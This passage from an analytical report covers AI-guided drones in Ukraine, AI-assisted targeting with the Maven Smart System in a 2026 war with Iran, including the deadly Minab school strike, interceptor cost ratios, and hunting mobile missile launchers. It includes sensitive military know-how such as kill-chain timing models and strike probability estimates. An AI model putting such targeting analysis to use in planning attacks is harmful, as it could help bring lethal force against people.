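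The hit rate before the new modules is just as uncertain. An unnamed Ukrainian official told Reuters in 2024 that the hit rate of manually controlled drones had fallen to between 30 and 50%, according to GZERO Media's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drones against Russia*. Pilots told CSIS that missions with small, cheap FPV drones usually succeed only 10 to 15% of the time, and that highly skilled pilots reach 30 to 50%. If the best crews received the new modules first, some of the improvement was due to their skill.

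The largest count comes from Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces, the military branch for drones. Its crews flew 197,710 strike sorties and destroyed or disabled 76,859 targets during 100 days in the summer of 2025, according to *Madyar sums up 100 days leading Unmanned Systems Forces*. That is about 39 targets for every 100 sorties. This ratio differs from a hit rate because two drones that hit the same truck count as one target. The total also combines drones with and without AI guidance.

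National totals allow another rough check. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence counted 819,737 video-confirmed strikes in 2025. The country built at least 4 million drones that year, so there was about one strike for every five drones built. The ministry reported in *The Defence Forces of Ukraine have hit more than 800,000 enemy targets* (2026) that Ukrainian forces had passed 800,000 strikes for 2026 by early June. At that pace they would reach about 1.9 million in a year. With output at around 10 million drones, that is again about one strike for every five built.

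If most drones had become four times as accurate, this ratio should have risen. It didn't, for several possible reasons. Output includes reconnaissance drones and a growing number that only attack other drones. Many attack drones may still have no AI guidance, and Russian soldiers have become harder to catch in the open. Unreported hits probably explain little of it, because units earn points for recorded strikes and can exchange the points for equipment. The gain for a single AI-guided drone may well be large, but the national figures don't show a fourfold gain across the army.

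Good guidance also can't make up for a poor aircraft. The German broadcaster DW reports that Ukrainian soldiers have complained about the HX-2, an AI-equipped drone made by the German company Helsing. In tests in 2025, many of the drones reportedly crashed soon after take-off and few hit their targets. Helsing disputes this and calls the first results encouraging.

### Why accuracy and numbers multiply each other

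Suppose each drone independently has a probability *p* of hitting its target. The probability that *n* drones all miss is (1 − p)ⁿ, so a commander who wants a 90% chance of at least one hit must send enough drones to bring that probability down to 0.1 or less. The last column of the table shows how many targets 110 drones would cover at that number per target.

| Success rate | Drones needed per target | Targets covered by 110 drones |
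|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22 | 5 |
| 40% | 5 | 22 |
| 80% | 2 | 55 |

An army that raises its hit rate from 10% to 80% can attack 11 times as many targets with the same stock of drones, or 22 times as many if it also doubles the stock. Ukraine's supply of FPV drones in 2025 was almost two and a half times its 2024 supply, so even doubling the hit rate would have meant nearly five times as many hits.

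The saving in money is similar. At $400 each, 22 drones without guidance cost $8,800. UNITED24 Media gives a price of $448 for an FPV drone with the TFL-1 module, so two of them cost $896. Because the module adds only 12% to the price of a drone, buyers face little of the trade-off between quality and quantity that air forces face with fighters.

AI guidance can also increase the number of drones an army can use. CSIS found that soldiers can learn the automatic functions in 30 minutes to a day, while manual FPV flying takes many hours of practice. An army short of pilots therefore gains in both accuracy and numbers.

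Some forecasts, however, overstated the gain from AI guidance. Breaking Defense calculated that a million AI-guided drones, each three or four times as likely to hit, would bring "easily a twelve-fold increase in killing power". Those drones were to make up half of Ukraine's purchases in 2025. If half of a fleet becomes four times as likely to hit and the other half stays the same, total hits rise to only two and a half times their previous level. The rest of the twelve-fold increase would have to come from a much larger fleet.

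The table also assumes that each drone succeeds or fails independently, but jamming can make them all fail together. Suppose nine out of ten trucks carry a jammer that stops every radio-controlled drone, and the tenth has no jammer and is always hit. The overall success rate is 10%, but sending 22 drones at a protected truck achieves no more than sending one. Sending more drones helps when they fail for unrelated reasons, such as pilot error or a bad fuse, but when they all fail for the same reason, a better drone is needed.

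### Countermeasures, and how long each advantage lasts

Jamming had badly reduced the value of ordinary FPV drones by 2024. Axe (2026) argues in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* that AI guidance has since largely solved the problem. By his account, the guidance came into large-scale use on short-range FPV drones in 2025 and on larger fixed-wing drones in 2026. From the spring of 2026, the fixed-wing drones attacked Russian convoys in a supply zone stretching about 150 miles behind the front. Jamming therefore had the advantage for perhaps two years.

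Longer flights still depend on communications, which others besides the enemy can cut. In November 2026, new speed restrictions on Starshield, a satellite service run by SpaceX, disrupted Ukrainian crews hunting Russian drones. Kryzhanivska cites a report that after three days every mission using the service had failed.

Nets and guns stop the drone itself. Both armies hang nets over supply roads and issue shotguns to soldiers. A net catches fibre-optic and AI-guided drones as readily as radio-controlled ones, but it can't cover an army on the move, and a well-placed explosion opens a hole for the next drone. Shooting down a drone takes very quick reactions. The Star's *Drones dominate Ukraine battlefield four years into fighting* (2026) describes how an FPV drone followed a Ukrainian drone pilot named Meskov into a building and shattered his knee before he could raise his rifle.

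Interceptor drones have changed the air defence of cities more than the fighting at the front. Russia attacks cities with Shahed-type drones, slow long-range aircraft of Iranian design. In December 2025 it launched 5,131 of them, of which 886 (17%) hit, according to the Institute for Science and International Security. Just Security reports that Ukraine was making up to 1,000 interceptor drones a day by early 2026, and that in February they brought down 70% of the Shaheds downed in the Kyiv region. Each interceptor costs less than $2,000, according to a charity that buys them (Powers, *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry*, 2026), which is far less than an air-defence missile costs.

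Russia responded with jet-powered Shaheds, which are faster and harder to catch. By late September Ukraine was shooting down 55% of them (Zoria 2026, *Ukraine's jet-drone kill rate just hit 55%*). In November Ukraine's prime minister warned that Russia could launch 6,500 that month (Myronyshena 2026, *Russia could launch 6,500 jet-powered Shahed-type drones at Ukraine in November*). If the interception rate stayed at 55%, about 2,900 would get through, though some of those would miss. Cheap interceptors thus held their advantage over the propeller-driven Shahed for less than a year before Russia's newer drones eroded it.

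Russia has improved its control links as well. Its long-range drones now form mesh networks, in which each drone can relay signals for others, and operators steer them at targets in Kyiv using live video (Moroziuk, 2026, *'Very difficult to defeat'*). Kryzhanivska reports that Russia struck Kyiv on 2 December 2026 with drones that use autonomous guidance. Aviation Week's *Fire Point Sees Signs FP-1 Success Rate Improving* describes a long and steep decline in the effectiveness of Ukraine's own long-range drone, the FP-1, before signs of recovery in 2026.

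According to CSIS, new hardware gives only a brief lead because an enemy can recover a crashed drone and copy it within weeks. Encrypted software takes longer to copy, and large-scale production takes longer still. This may be why the fight over jamming lasted years while individual drone designs became outdated in months.

### Have drones transformed land war?

The argument that drones have transformed warfare rests mainly on casualties. The Kyiv Independent attributes about 80% of battlefield casualties to small drones. Ukraine's defence ministry says drones account for more than 90% of enemy targets hit. The Australian Army Research Centre rates drones as having twice the lethality and intelligence value of all Ukraine's other weapons combined.

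Tactics have changed too. Firsov says Russian assault groups shrank from 30 to 50 men early in the war to just two to four. He attributes this to the number of drones, and to the screens on which Ukrainian commanders can watch anyone who moves. Behind the front, drones and ground robots now carry supplies and evacuate the wounded. In ChinaTalk's *WarTalk*, the military analyst Rob Lee describes a "kill zone" in which soldiers spend most of their time under cover because going outside is so dangerous.

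Sceptics accept most of these facts but doubt that drones are enough on their own. Jakub Jajcay, a Slovak volunteer who served for six months on a Ukrainian FPV team, described his disappointment with the drones in *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* (2025). Jamming was one of his main complaints. Axe replies that Jajcay was right at the time but that the technology has since advanced. *NATO Should Not Replace Traditional Firepower with 'Drones'*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues more broadly that over-reliance on drones has caused Ukraine's forces significant problems and that Western armies shouldn't copy it. Small Wars Journal calls drones a stopgap for many smaller countries and armed groups that lack money, soldiers or better weapons.

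The casualty figures can't settle this, because they record only the weapon that struck the final blow. A drone may kill soldiers after mines or artillery have forced them to leave their vehicles and walk. Ukraine might also have fired more shells and fewer drones with a larger supply of shells. A manufacturers' representative told CSIS that Ukrainian commanders use small drones to wear down the defences around an important target so that artillery can destroy it. According to Euromaidan Press, artillery remains the core of Russia's offensive power, even though Ukrainian attacks have cut its rate of fire.

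Events in 2026 support both camps. Russian advances largely stalled, and the Kyiv Independent gives much of the credit to drones. But an analyst in RUSI's *How AI drones are changing the war in Ukraine* attributes Ukraine's improvement more to better integration of drones, infantry and artillery than to the drones alone. The sceptics have the better explanation of how Ukraine regained ground, because soldiers still had to occupy it. Their case is weaker on defence, because an army that can no longer gather 50 men for an attack is fighting a different kind of war, even if drones are not the only weapons preventing it.

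### Where numbers were enough and where quality mattered

Cheap drones have made the most difference against numerous, lightly protected targets fairly close to the front, such as infantry on foot and trucks on supply roads. Their range is growing. Amir (2026), in *Price of record-breaking Ukraine AI FPV drone slashed to $500*, describes an AI-guided FPV drone that reportedly hit Russian logistics 110 km away. Producing drones in large numbers also requires a steady supply of commercial electronics. Bondar found that American companies had made more than half of the AI-related components recovered from Russian drones, despite sanctions.

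Deeper targets are out of reach of short-range FPV drones, however many are used, and finding and hitting them has required better drones and much more preparation. The Lyutyi, a Ukrainian long-range drone, is reportedly responsible for up to 80% of successful attacks on Russian oil refineries. CSIS describes such missions as having routes with more than 1,000 waypoints to avoid air defences, and a plan of 15 to 20 pages that covers the flight minute by minute. In a 2024 demonstration, an American V-BAT reconnaissance drone flew 95 km into contested territory and found a Russian air-defence battery, which Ukrainian forces then hit with guided rockets.

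A high price didn't guarantee quality, though. Skydio, an American company, designed its X2 drone to US military requirements from the early 2010s, when jamming was a minor concern. The drone used fixed radio frequencies, and Russian jammers defeated it. Skydio's staff made more than 30 visits to Ukraine before they had a replacement that could cope with jamming.

The balance could also differ in a shorter war. Kaushal finds in *The Evolution of Russia's Precision Strike* that Russia has adopted "mass precision" in Ukraine but still has no coherent way to restore manoeuvre. He argues that Russia would need to do well in the opening period of a war with NATO, which is a reason to buy more expensive weapons that are more likely to get through air defences and hit vital targets.

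## The 2026 war with Iran: AI-assisted precision strikes against cheap drones and missiles

The United States and Israel began a war against Iran on 28 February 2026. Their air forces attacked with expensive aircraft and accurate weapons, and American staff used AI to help pick targets. Iran couldn't stop the bombing and replied with thousands of drones and missiles. This war is better evidence than the one in Ukraine of how large numbers of cheap weapons fare against a more capable force, because in Ukraine both armies rely on cheap drones and neither controls the air.

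### How the war has gone

The opening strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, along with many senior officials and commanders. Iran fired back at Israel and the Gulf states, including American bases there, and blocked trade through the Strait of Hormuz, the narrow exit from the Persian Gulf. Heavy fighting lasted 39 days, until a ceasefire on 8 April. In June the United States and Iran signed a memorandum aimed at ending the war, but the ceasefire collapsed in July after Iranian attacks on commercial ships.

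The two sides were still exchanging strikes in early December, though less intensely than in the spring, according to ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026). The US Navy was blockading Iran's ports, while Iran said it controlled the strait and had attacked ships passing through it. Talks had stalled. Reuters' *Iran says contacts over ending war continue as talks end* (2026) describes a round with Qatari mediators that produced altered proposals but no breakthrough.

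### Thirteen thousand targets

American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. By 8 April the White House counted more than 13,000, according to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026). The total included more than 2,000 command-and-control targets, 1,500 air-defence targets and 1,450 industrial ones. After the first day the average was about 325 a day, which is consistent with the CSIS estimate of 300 to 500 a day after the third week, quoted by Al-Monitor (2026).

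The AI tools, including Claude, worked inside the Maven Smart System. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* explains how an officer uses it. Image-recognition software draws a yellow box around possible targets in satellite pictures and drone video. Maven shows them on a single map with radar data, intercepted signals and other intelligence. In 2024, Central Command's version already drew on 179 sources. Once the officer selects a target, the software compares the time, distance and fuel each aircraft or missile would need to strike it. The officer chooses one, orders the strike and watches the result on the same screen. Klare adds that Maven can process the damage reports and produce a new target list within minutes.

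Claude's part is less clear. *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026) says the Wall Street Journal mentioned its use in intelligence assessments, target identification and simulated battles. The Washington Post, as summarised by The Decoder, reported that the system suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance. Hours before the strikes, after a dispute with Anthropic, President Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude. But Olson notes that the Pentagon had built Claude so deeply into its systems that removing it would take months.

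It is hard to say how much all this added. CSIS calls the first day's total a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven, but gives no earlier figure for comparison. The best-documented gain is the reduction in staff. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, an American targeting team of about 20 people using AI matched the performance of the team of more than 2,000 from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. A country willing to assign 2,000 people could apparently have worked just as fast without AI. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment to Al-Monitor on how Maven had performed against Iran.

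Faster strikes also exhaust the target list sooner. By July Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, had reportedly told Washington that the list of Iranian targets was "mostly exhausted" (O'Connor 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*), but Iran was still fighting. Steven Feldstein, a former American official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with military victory. Steckler similarly finds that AI made the air campaign significantly faster and larger without bringing strategic success.

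### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two American cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, southern Iran. A UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, 123 of them children, and found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Other counts are as high as 175. The building had once been part of a military base, and American records still listed it as a Revolutionary Guard facility.

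Accounts differ on how much AI contributed. In March, Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed people working with outdated information. A later Bloomberg investigation, summarised by EconoTimes, reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target and that some staff trusted its recommendations too much. Specialists in preventing civilian harm never assessed the site, which Bloomberg linked partly to staff cuts. The Pentagon has not published its own inquiry. The Semafor and Bloomberg accounts are compatible, because people failed to correct the site's label, Maven recommended it as a target, and other people failed to check the recommendation.

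American forces made such mistakes before they used language models for targeting. Crootof (2026) compares Minab with a 2015 strike on a medical facility in Afghanistan that killed at least 42 people and a 2021 strike that killed ten civilians. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that AI can speed up this type of error if it simply copies existing procedures. He added that militaries can't tell whether their tools make things better or worse unless they assess the results.

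AI might also catch some of these errors. The Decoder describes a proposal to compare target lists automatically with public services such as Google Maps and send any mismatch to a person for review. That could have helped in Minab, where public information showed a school and satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance. More accurate missiles would not have helped, because the planners had chosen the wrong building.

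### What Iran launched, and what got through

Iran launched more than 2,200 missiles and 4,400 drones at countries in the region during the 39 days, according to Foreign Affairs' *Losing the War of the Future* (2026). Many of the drones were Shaheds, which Russia also fires at Ukrainian cities. Al Majalla's *UAE bears the brunt of Iran attacks in the Gulf* estimates that 80 to 83% of launches in the first month were aimed at Gulf states and the rest at Israel.

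The United Arab Emirates (UAE), the most heavily attacked Gulf state, had reported 253 ballistic missiles and 1,440 drones by 9 March, according to Kiprinform's *Gulf states report Iranian missile and drone attacks during US-Israeli air war* (2026). Defenders intercepted 233 of the missiles, while 18 fell into the sea and two landed on UAE territory. They also intercepted 1,359 of the drones, or 94%, and the other 81 came down inside the country. Qatar had stopped only 24 of 39 drones by 3 March, according to Reuters (2026). These figures come from the defending governments, which had an interest in reporting success, and they don't show what the remaining drones hit.

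The small share of Iranian drones and missiles that got through destroyed or damaged at least eight American aircraft, hit several radars and killed seven American service members. The worst equipment loss was an E-3 Sentry, a radar aircraft worth about $300 million, which left the United States with only 15. Missiles, not cheap drones, destroyed the E-3 and hit five refuelling aircraft. Park concludes in *Renewed Iran War Would Test Diminished Interceptor Inventories* that the attacks caused casualties and extensive damage to bases but did not reduce American and allied operations.

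Stopping the rest used up interceptors, the missiles that defenders fire at incoming weapons. The United States had about 2,330 of its newest Patriot interceptors before the war and used 1,060 to 1,430 of them in the first 39 days, according to Small Wars Journal. CSIS estimated that only 759 to 827 remained by late July, Stars and Stripes (2026) reported. The stock of THAAD interceptors, which stop ballistic missiles at greater heights, had fallen from 452 to between 234 and 278. The shortage also affected American bases elsewhere. In August, AP's *Iran war has burned through 65% of US Patriot missiles, analysis says* (2026) described Patriot stocks in Europe as "beyond critical".

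### The cost-exchange ratio

To calculate the cost-exchange ratio, divide the defender's spending by the attacker's. If the defender fires *n* interceptors at a price of *c* each, and the incoming weapon costs *a*, then:

cost-exchange ratio = nc / a

Above one, the defender spends more than the attacker. Below one, the attacker spends more.

In the Foreign Affairs article, Paul Scharre of CNAS puts the cost of a Shahed at $35,000, or only $7,000 by some recent estimates, and that of a Patriot interceptor at $4 million (Scharre 2026). The Coyote and Merops interceptors cost much less, at about $125,000 and $15,000 respectively. The table shows the cost of stopping 100 Shaheds if every shot hits. The last row uses the price of Ukraine's interceptor drones, under $2,000 each.

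| Interceptor | Cost of stopping 100 drones | Ratio if a Shahed costs $35,000 | Ratio if a Shahed costs $7,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot | $400 million | 114 | 571 |
| Coyote | $12.5 million | 3.6 | 18 |
| Merops | $1.5 million | 0.4 | 2.1 |
| Ukrainian interceptor drone | under $0.2 million | under 0.06 | under 0.3 |

The choice of interceptor can therefore reverse the cost ratio, and so can the price of the drone. A Merops interceptor costs less than half as much as a $35,000 Shahed but twice as much as a $7,000 one. A gun has the advantage whenever the ammunition for each kill costs less than the drone. But guns have a short range, so an army needs one near every place it wants to protect, and the ratio doesn't include the cost of guns and crews that never engage a drone.

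Defenders probably seldom fired Patriots at Shaheds in this war, though that pairing is often cited as proof that cheap drones are winning. Bloomberg's *Sustained Iran Missile Attacks Add Pressure on US to Defend Gulf* (2026) reports that by 30 March defenders of the Gulf states had used at least 2,400 interceptors against almost 1,200 ballistic missiles and 4,000 Shaheds. Fabian Hoffmann, a missile researcher cited by Hvylya, assumes an average of 2.5 interceptors for each ballistic missile. Even at two each, the ballistic missiles alone would account for all 2,400. The official counts are incomplete, but they suggest that defenders stopped most of the drones with other weapons.

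### Value, stocks and production

The ratio leaves out the value of what the interceptor protects. If only money mattered, a commander should fire whenever the expected damage prevented is worth more than the shot. Suppose a Shahed is flying towards a parked E-3 and a Patriot would certainly stop it. The shot costs $4 million and the aircraft $300 million, so firing makes sense if the drone has more than a 1.3% chance of destroying the aircraft, even though the defender spends 114 times as much as the attacker. If the drone is heading for empty desert, firing even a Merops would waste money.

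This reasoning assumes the defender can buy another Patriot, but in the short run it can't. At 2.5 interceptors per missile, the stock left in late July would stop about 300 to 330 ballistic missiles. Iran fired 137 at the UAE alone on the first day of the war. Park sees no good alternative to Patriot and THAAD against ballistic missiles, so every Patriot fired at a drone leaves one fewer for missiles that cheaper weapons can't stop.

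A Patriot missile takes about three and a half years from order to delivery, according to Small Wars Journal. CSIS's *Rebuilding U.S. Missile Inventory* estimates that the interceptor stock will take three years or more to recover. Even if the United States replaced 1,430 interceptors in three years, it would add only 1.3 a day. American forces used at least 27 a day during the 39 days of heavy fighting, about 20 times as many.

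Money is a smaller problem. By August the United States had used about 1,500 Patriots, worth $5.9 billion at $3.9 million each. That is about an eighth of the $48.3 billion that the Pentagon estimated the war had cost by November. CSIS's *Six Reasons Why the United States Is Low on Munitions* judges that the immediate problem is "not money, but time". It also finds that enough missiles remain for any plausible scenario in the war with Iran. The danger would come in a second war, particularly one with China.

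Attackers also have limited stocks and production, and bombing can reduce both. If an air strike destroys a launcher that would have fired ten more ballistic missiles, it saves the defenders about 25 interceptors, worth nearly $100 million. A ratio that counts only what happens after launch leaves out this saving.

Defenders also improve with experience. When the US Navy first fought off drones and missiles from the Houthis, Iran's allies in Yemen, it fired hundreds of expensive interceptors. CSIS notes that it fired fewer of them as crews became better at using cheaper weapons. A poor cost ratio early in a war may therefore improve if cheaper weapons are available.

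### Is the field levelling?

Scharre argues that the war was America's first experience of an era in which drones and AI make the United States and its adversaries more evenly matched. The American lead in stealth and guided weapons depended on technology that few others had. Cheap drones need no special technology, and AI comes from commercial companies whose advances spread within months. He expects that within a few months China's military will have models as capable as those the Americans used against Iran, and that armed groups will follow. He thinks the United States can't regain a lasting technological lead, so success will depend on which military adopts the technology fastest. He wants the Pentagon to buy far more cheap drones and interceptors, which it has struggled to do.

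But Iran suffered heavy losses. Its enemies killed its leader on the first day and struck 13,000 targets, while its own attacks destroyed or damaged at least eight American aircraft. By mid-March, American and Israeli strikes had degraded Iran's ability to retaliate, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Iranian Ballistic Missiles, Cruise Missiles, and Drones* (2026). Before the war, the air-power analyst Justin Bronk argued in *Foreign Affairs* that small drones are so effective in Ukraine partly because neither side has air superiority, meaning enough control of the sky to operate there without serious interference. The United States and Israel had air superiority over Iran and kept it despite Iran's drones.

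Iran's launch rate supports both sides of the argument. Janes calculates that ballistic missile launches at the UAE fell from 137 on the first day to an average of about nine a day from the third day. The rate had not fallen further by 17 March, although American forces were still hitting hundreds of targets a day. The bombing may have destroyed most of the launchers within reach, or Iran may have saved its missiles for a long war. But Bloomberg reported that some of the heaviest ballistic missile attacks on the Gulf since the war began came in the last weekend of March.

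Much of the disagreement comes from using different measures of success. The two sides were nowhere near equal in their ability to destroy each other's forces. But a weaker country may only need to do enough damage to make its opponent stop fighting, and by that measure Scharre has a strong case. Iran still threatens shipping in the strait after nine months, and O'Connor reports that even Trump acknowledged the war probably contributed to his party's defeat in the November elections. This war gives weaker support to the half of Scharre's argument that concerns AI, because the Iranian successes he describes came from missiles and drones, while the United States used the AI.

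### AI, cheap electronics and control of the air

AI most clearly made targeting faster and reduced the number of people it required. It probably helped the United States hit so many targets on the first day, when surprise mattered most. AI did little to protect the aircraft that dropped the bombs, and the 2003 comparison suggests that a much larger staff could have produced similar target lists without it.

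Cheap electronics explain the drone attacks. A Shahed doesn't need AI to reach a fixed target, such as an airfield or refinery, because it can use satellite navigation. The drones kept defences busy for weeks and cost Iran little. At $35,000 each, 4,400 of them come to $154 million, about half the price of one E-3. But ballistic missiles, an older and more expensive technology, destroyed the E-3 and probably used up most of the Patriots.

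Ordinary air superiority accounts for most of the destruction in Iran, and it also made precision strikes cheaper. CSIS points out that a JDAM, a bomb with a satellite guidance kit, has the same precision and explosive power as a Tomahawk cruise missile. The United States has large stocks of these cheaper bombs, but an aircraft has to fly over enemy territory to drop one. Once expensive aircraft had suppressed Iran's air defences, the Americans could use accurate weapons in large numbers. The campaign combined mass with capability, as would the mixed forces of drones and fighters that the Mitchell Institute recommends.

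The war is a poor test of RAND's claim that AI favours mass. RAND's framework assumes that both sides have advanced AI, but the known uses of AI in this war were mostly on the American side. AI could still strengthen mass through cheap defences. The Merops, which uses AI to attack drones, costs $15,000, less than 0.5 per cent of the price of a Patriot. Defenders who could buy thousands of Merops could save their Patriots for ballistic missiles.

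## The search for mobile missile launchers: from the 1991 Scud hunt to AI-assisted targeting

Destroying a launcher before it fires saves the interceptors that defenders would have used against its missiles, but the attacker has to find it first. The best-documented attempt came in early 1991, when the United States and its allies hunted the trucks from which Iraq was firing Scud ballistic missiles at Israel and Saudi Arabia. The coalition controlled the air over a largely flat desert, yet nobody has proved that its aircraft destroyed a single mobile launcher. Those who think launchers are becoming easier to find argue that the hunt failed because of problems that better sensors and faster software can now solve.

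### The hunt of 1991

Iraq fired 88 Scuds in about six weeks. They were too inaccurate to do much military damage, and General Norman Schwarzkopf, the coalition's commander, considered them irrelevant. But Arab governments might have left the coalition if Israel had retaliated, so Washington pressed its commanders to stop the launches.

*Crossbow and Gulf War Counter-Scud Efforts* (Kipphut, 2003) counts 1,460 strikes on Scud-related targets. Half were against fixed launch sites and structures that might be hiding launchers, such as overpasses, and 30% were against factories and other infrastructure. Only 15%, or about 220 strikes, were against launchers in the open. *Scud War, Round Two*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, gives a higher total of 2,493 sorties. Patrols that never found a launcher probably explain the difference. *Square Peg in a Round Hole*, a 2026 essay by the pseudonymous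 secretaryrofdefenserock, counts about 1,000 patrols that attacked other targets instead.

Aircrews and special forces claimed to have destroyed about 100 launchers, but post-war investigators could not confirm any of these kills. Most of the targets they hit seem to have been decoys, fuel tankers and other trucks. *Special Operations Forces and Elusive Enemy Ground Targets* (Rosenau, 2001) reports that UN inspectors later found 19 mobile launchers in Iraq. Estimates of how many Iraq had during the war centre on 36. The difference of 17 is not evidence of kills, because 36 was only an estimate and the inspectors may have missed some launchers.

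Poor planning caused some of the failure. The planners concentrated on 28 fixed launch positions in Iraq's western desert, which Iraq never used. Commanders turned to the mobile launchers four days into the campaign, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Scud War, Round Three*. The planners also expected one to three hours' warning of a launch. Soviet crews took up to 90 minutes to set up and fire a Scud, but the Iraqis had cut this to less than 30.

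Aircrews also had trouble recognising launchers. On the infrared and radar sensors of 1991, a launcher looked almost the same as any other large truck. Pilots spotted launchers by eye 42 times, but could locate them well enough to release a weapon only eight times. More than 80% of launches took place at night, often under low cloud. In a pre-war test, secretaryrofdefenserock writes, American crews had less than a 50% chance of finding a launcher even when they had its exact coordinates.

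The hunt may still have slowed Iraq's launches. GulfLINK (1996), a Pentagon archive, credits it with cutting them from five a day in the first ten days to one a day afterwards. Rosenau is more doubtful because launches picked up again in the last week and, after the first week, Iraq fired at Saudi Arabia about as often as at Israel, although special forces searched only the area facing Israel. The similar rates cast more doubt on the effect of the ground teams than on that of the aircraft, which patrolled both areas.

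Kipphut blames the planners for ignoring the Allies' failure to stop German missile launches from the air in the Second World War. The Allies flew nearly 69,000 sorties against Germany's V-1 and V-2 missiles. They wrecked the permanent launch sites, but German crews moved to small, camouflaged ones and averaged 80 launches a day in the summer of 1944. The launches stopped only when ground troops overran the sites.

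### The transparent battlefield

The US Air Force remained optimistic despite these failures. In 1996 its chief of staff, General Ronald Fogleman, predicted that in the first quarter of the 21st century it would become possible to find, track and target anything that moved on the surface of the Earth. The 1999 Kosovo war was an early disappointment. NATO claimed to have destroyed about a third of Serbia's armour, but its own analysts later found fewer than 20 destroyed tanks.

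The prediction has become more plausible since then. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) describes a growing ability among major powers to destroy moving targets, and links the wider change in warfare to AI, drones, cloud computing and data analytics. A forecast from the US Department of Defense gives a 71 to 85% chance that better surveillance will create "unprecedented visibility". But *Obstructive Warfare* argues that AI will fall short of what futurists expect, because long-range sensors and weapons don't solve the basic problems of fighting on land.

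### Six steps from detection to strike

A military hunting mobile launchers has to detect a possible target, classify it, track it, pass its position to someone with a weapon, strike it and assess the damage. A failure at any step can spoil the attempt.

*Detection* means noticing that something is there. British patrols could see the fireball of a Scud launch from 30 miles away, but by then the missile had gone. Catching a launcher earlier means searching images of a very large area, and western Iraq's roughly 75,000 square kilometres are a lot for analysts to check by eye. Software can check every image as it arrives. RAND's *Meeting the Challenge of Elusive Ground Targets* called for a system that would watch a large area, automatically discard most false targets and show aircrews a detailed picture of the few that remained.

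*Classification* means deciding what the object is. AI could improve accuracy most at this step, since software can compare an object's shape, heat and movement using several sensors at once. The software has to be very accurate, though. If it mistook one ordinary truck in a hundred for a launcher, it would wrongly flag 200 trucks in a region that has 20,000.

*Tracking* means following the target as it moves. AI can match a truck in one image with the same truck in the next and work out which roads it could have taken in between. This works only if a drone stays overhead or satellites pass often, and it doesn't work while the truck is in a tunnel.

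AI saves the most time in *passing on* the position. A British patrol that found a launcher in 1991 reported it to air headquarters in Riyadh, which passed the report to a radar aircraft, which passed it to a fighter. It took 50 minutes or more from sighting to bombing. At first the patrols had no agreed procedure and called pilots on an emergency radio channel. Software can send the coordinates to the best-placed aircraft within seconds, although an officer may still take several minutes to approve the attack.

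How long the *strike* takes depends mainly on distance. A jet flying at 900 km/h needs ten minutes to cover 150 km, however good its software is. Guidance like that on Ukraine's drones can help the weapon hit a truck that has started to move.

*Assessment* means working out what the strike destroyed. Software can compare images from before and after an attack much faster than people can. But a burnt-out decoy may look like a burnt-out launcher, and finders who count it as a kill will stop looking for a launcher that still works.

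### Racing a launcher

Suppose a launcher drives off at 48 km/h, or 0.8 km a minute, just after a satellite has seen it. If nothing tracks it, then *t* minutes later it could be anywhere in a circle with this area:

area = π(0.8t)² square kilometres

The search area is about 5,000 square kilometres with the 50-minute delay of 1991 and about 200 with a ten-minute delay. The area grows with the square of the delay, so cutting the delay to a fifth cuts the area to a twenty-fifth.

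It is better to attack while the launcher is still standing in the open. Let *T* be the number of minutes the crew needs to set up and fire, *t* the delay between detection and strike, and *R* the time between satellite passes. The weapon arrives in time only if a satellite passes during the first T − t minutes. If the crew begins at a random moment, then:

chance of a strike in time = (T − t) / R

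The chance is zero if t is longer than T, and it is capped at 100%. The table assumes that the software always recognises the launcher and the weapon never misses.

| Set-up time (T) | Delay (t) | Time between passes (R) | Chance of a strike in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 minutes | 50 minutes | 60 minutes | 67% |
| 30 minutes | 50 minutes | 60 minutes | 0% |
| 30 minutes | 10 minutes | 60 minutes | 33% |
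| 30 minutes | 10 minutes | 20 minutes | 100% |

With a 50-minute delay, the coalition might have caught many crews who followed Soviet practice, but it had no chance against crews who fired within half an hour. By cutting the delay to ten minutes, AI could raise the chance of catching these faster crews to 33%. Removing the last ten minutes would raise it to only 50%, while tripling the number of satellites would raise it to 100%.

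Finders also get more than one try. A launcher that has a 33% chance of being destroyed each time it sets up has less than a 2% chance of surviving ten launches. A hunt that fails two times out of three can therefore destroy most of a missile force, as long as the launchers keep coming out to fire.

### What Maven has shown so far

American officers used the Maven Smart System to select targets in Iran, and the system is now spreading through NATO. NATO's Joint Warfare Centre reports in *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026) that the alliance's version reached "full technical operational capability" on 22 June 2026. It connects NATO's command systems and can run AI models from several companies, including Mistral and Meta. Rozouvan (2026), in *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO*, adds that it is cleared for classified networks.

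In Forces News' *Melting the frozen middle*, from November 2026, Colonel Arnel David, who directs the project, says that generals and admirals are enthusiastic but many of his own peers would rather stick with PowerPoint. The article describes the system's capability as "initial", contrary to NATO's own announcement, but everyone in Allied Command Operations, which runs NATO's military operations, can use it. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reports that the Marine Corps gave all its commands access to Maven in October. In *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026), the Pentagon's AI chief says that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analysing data.

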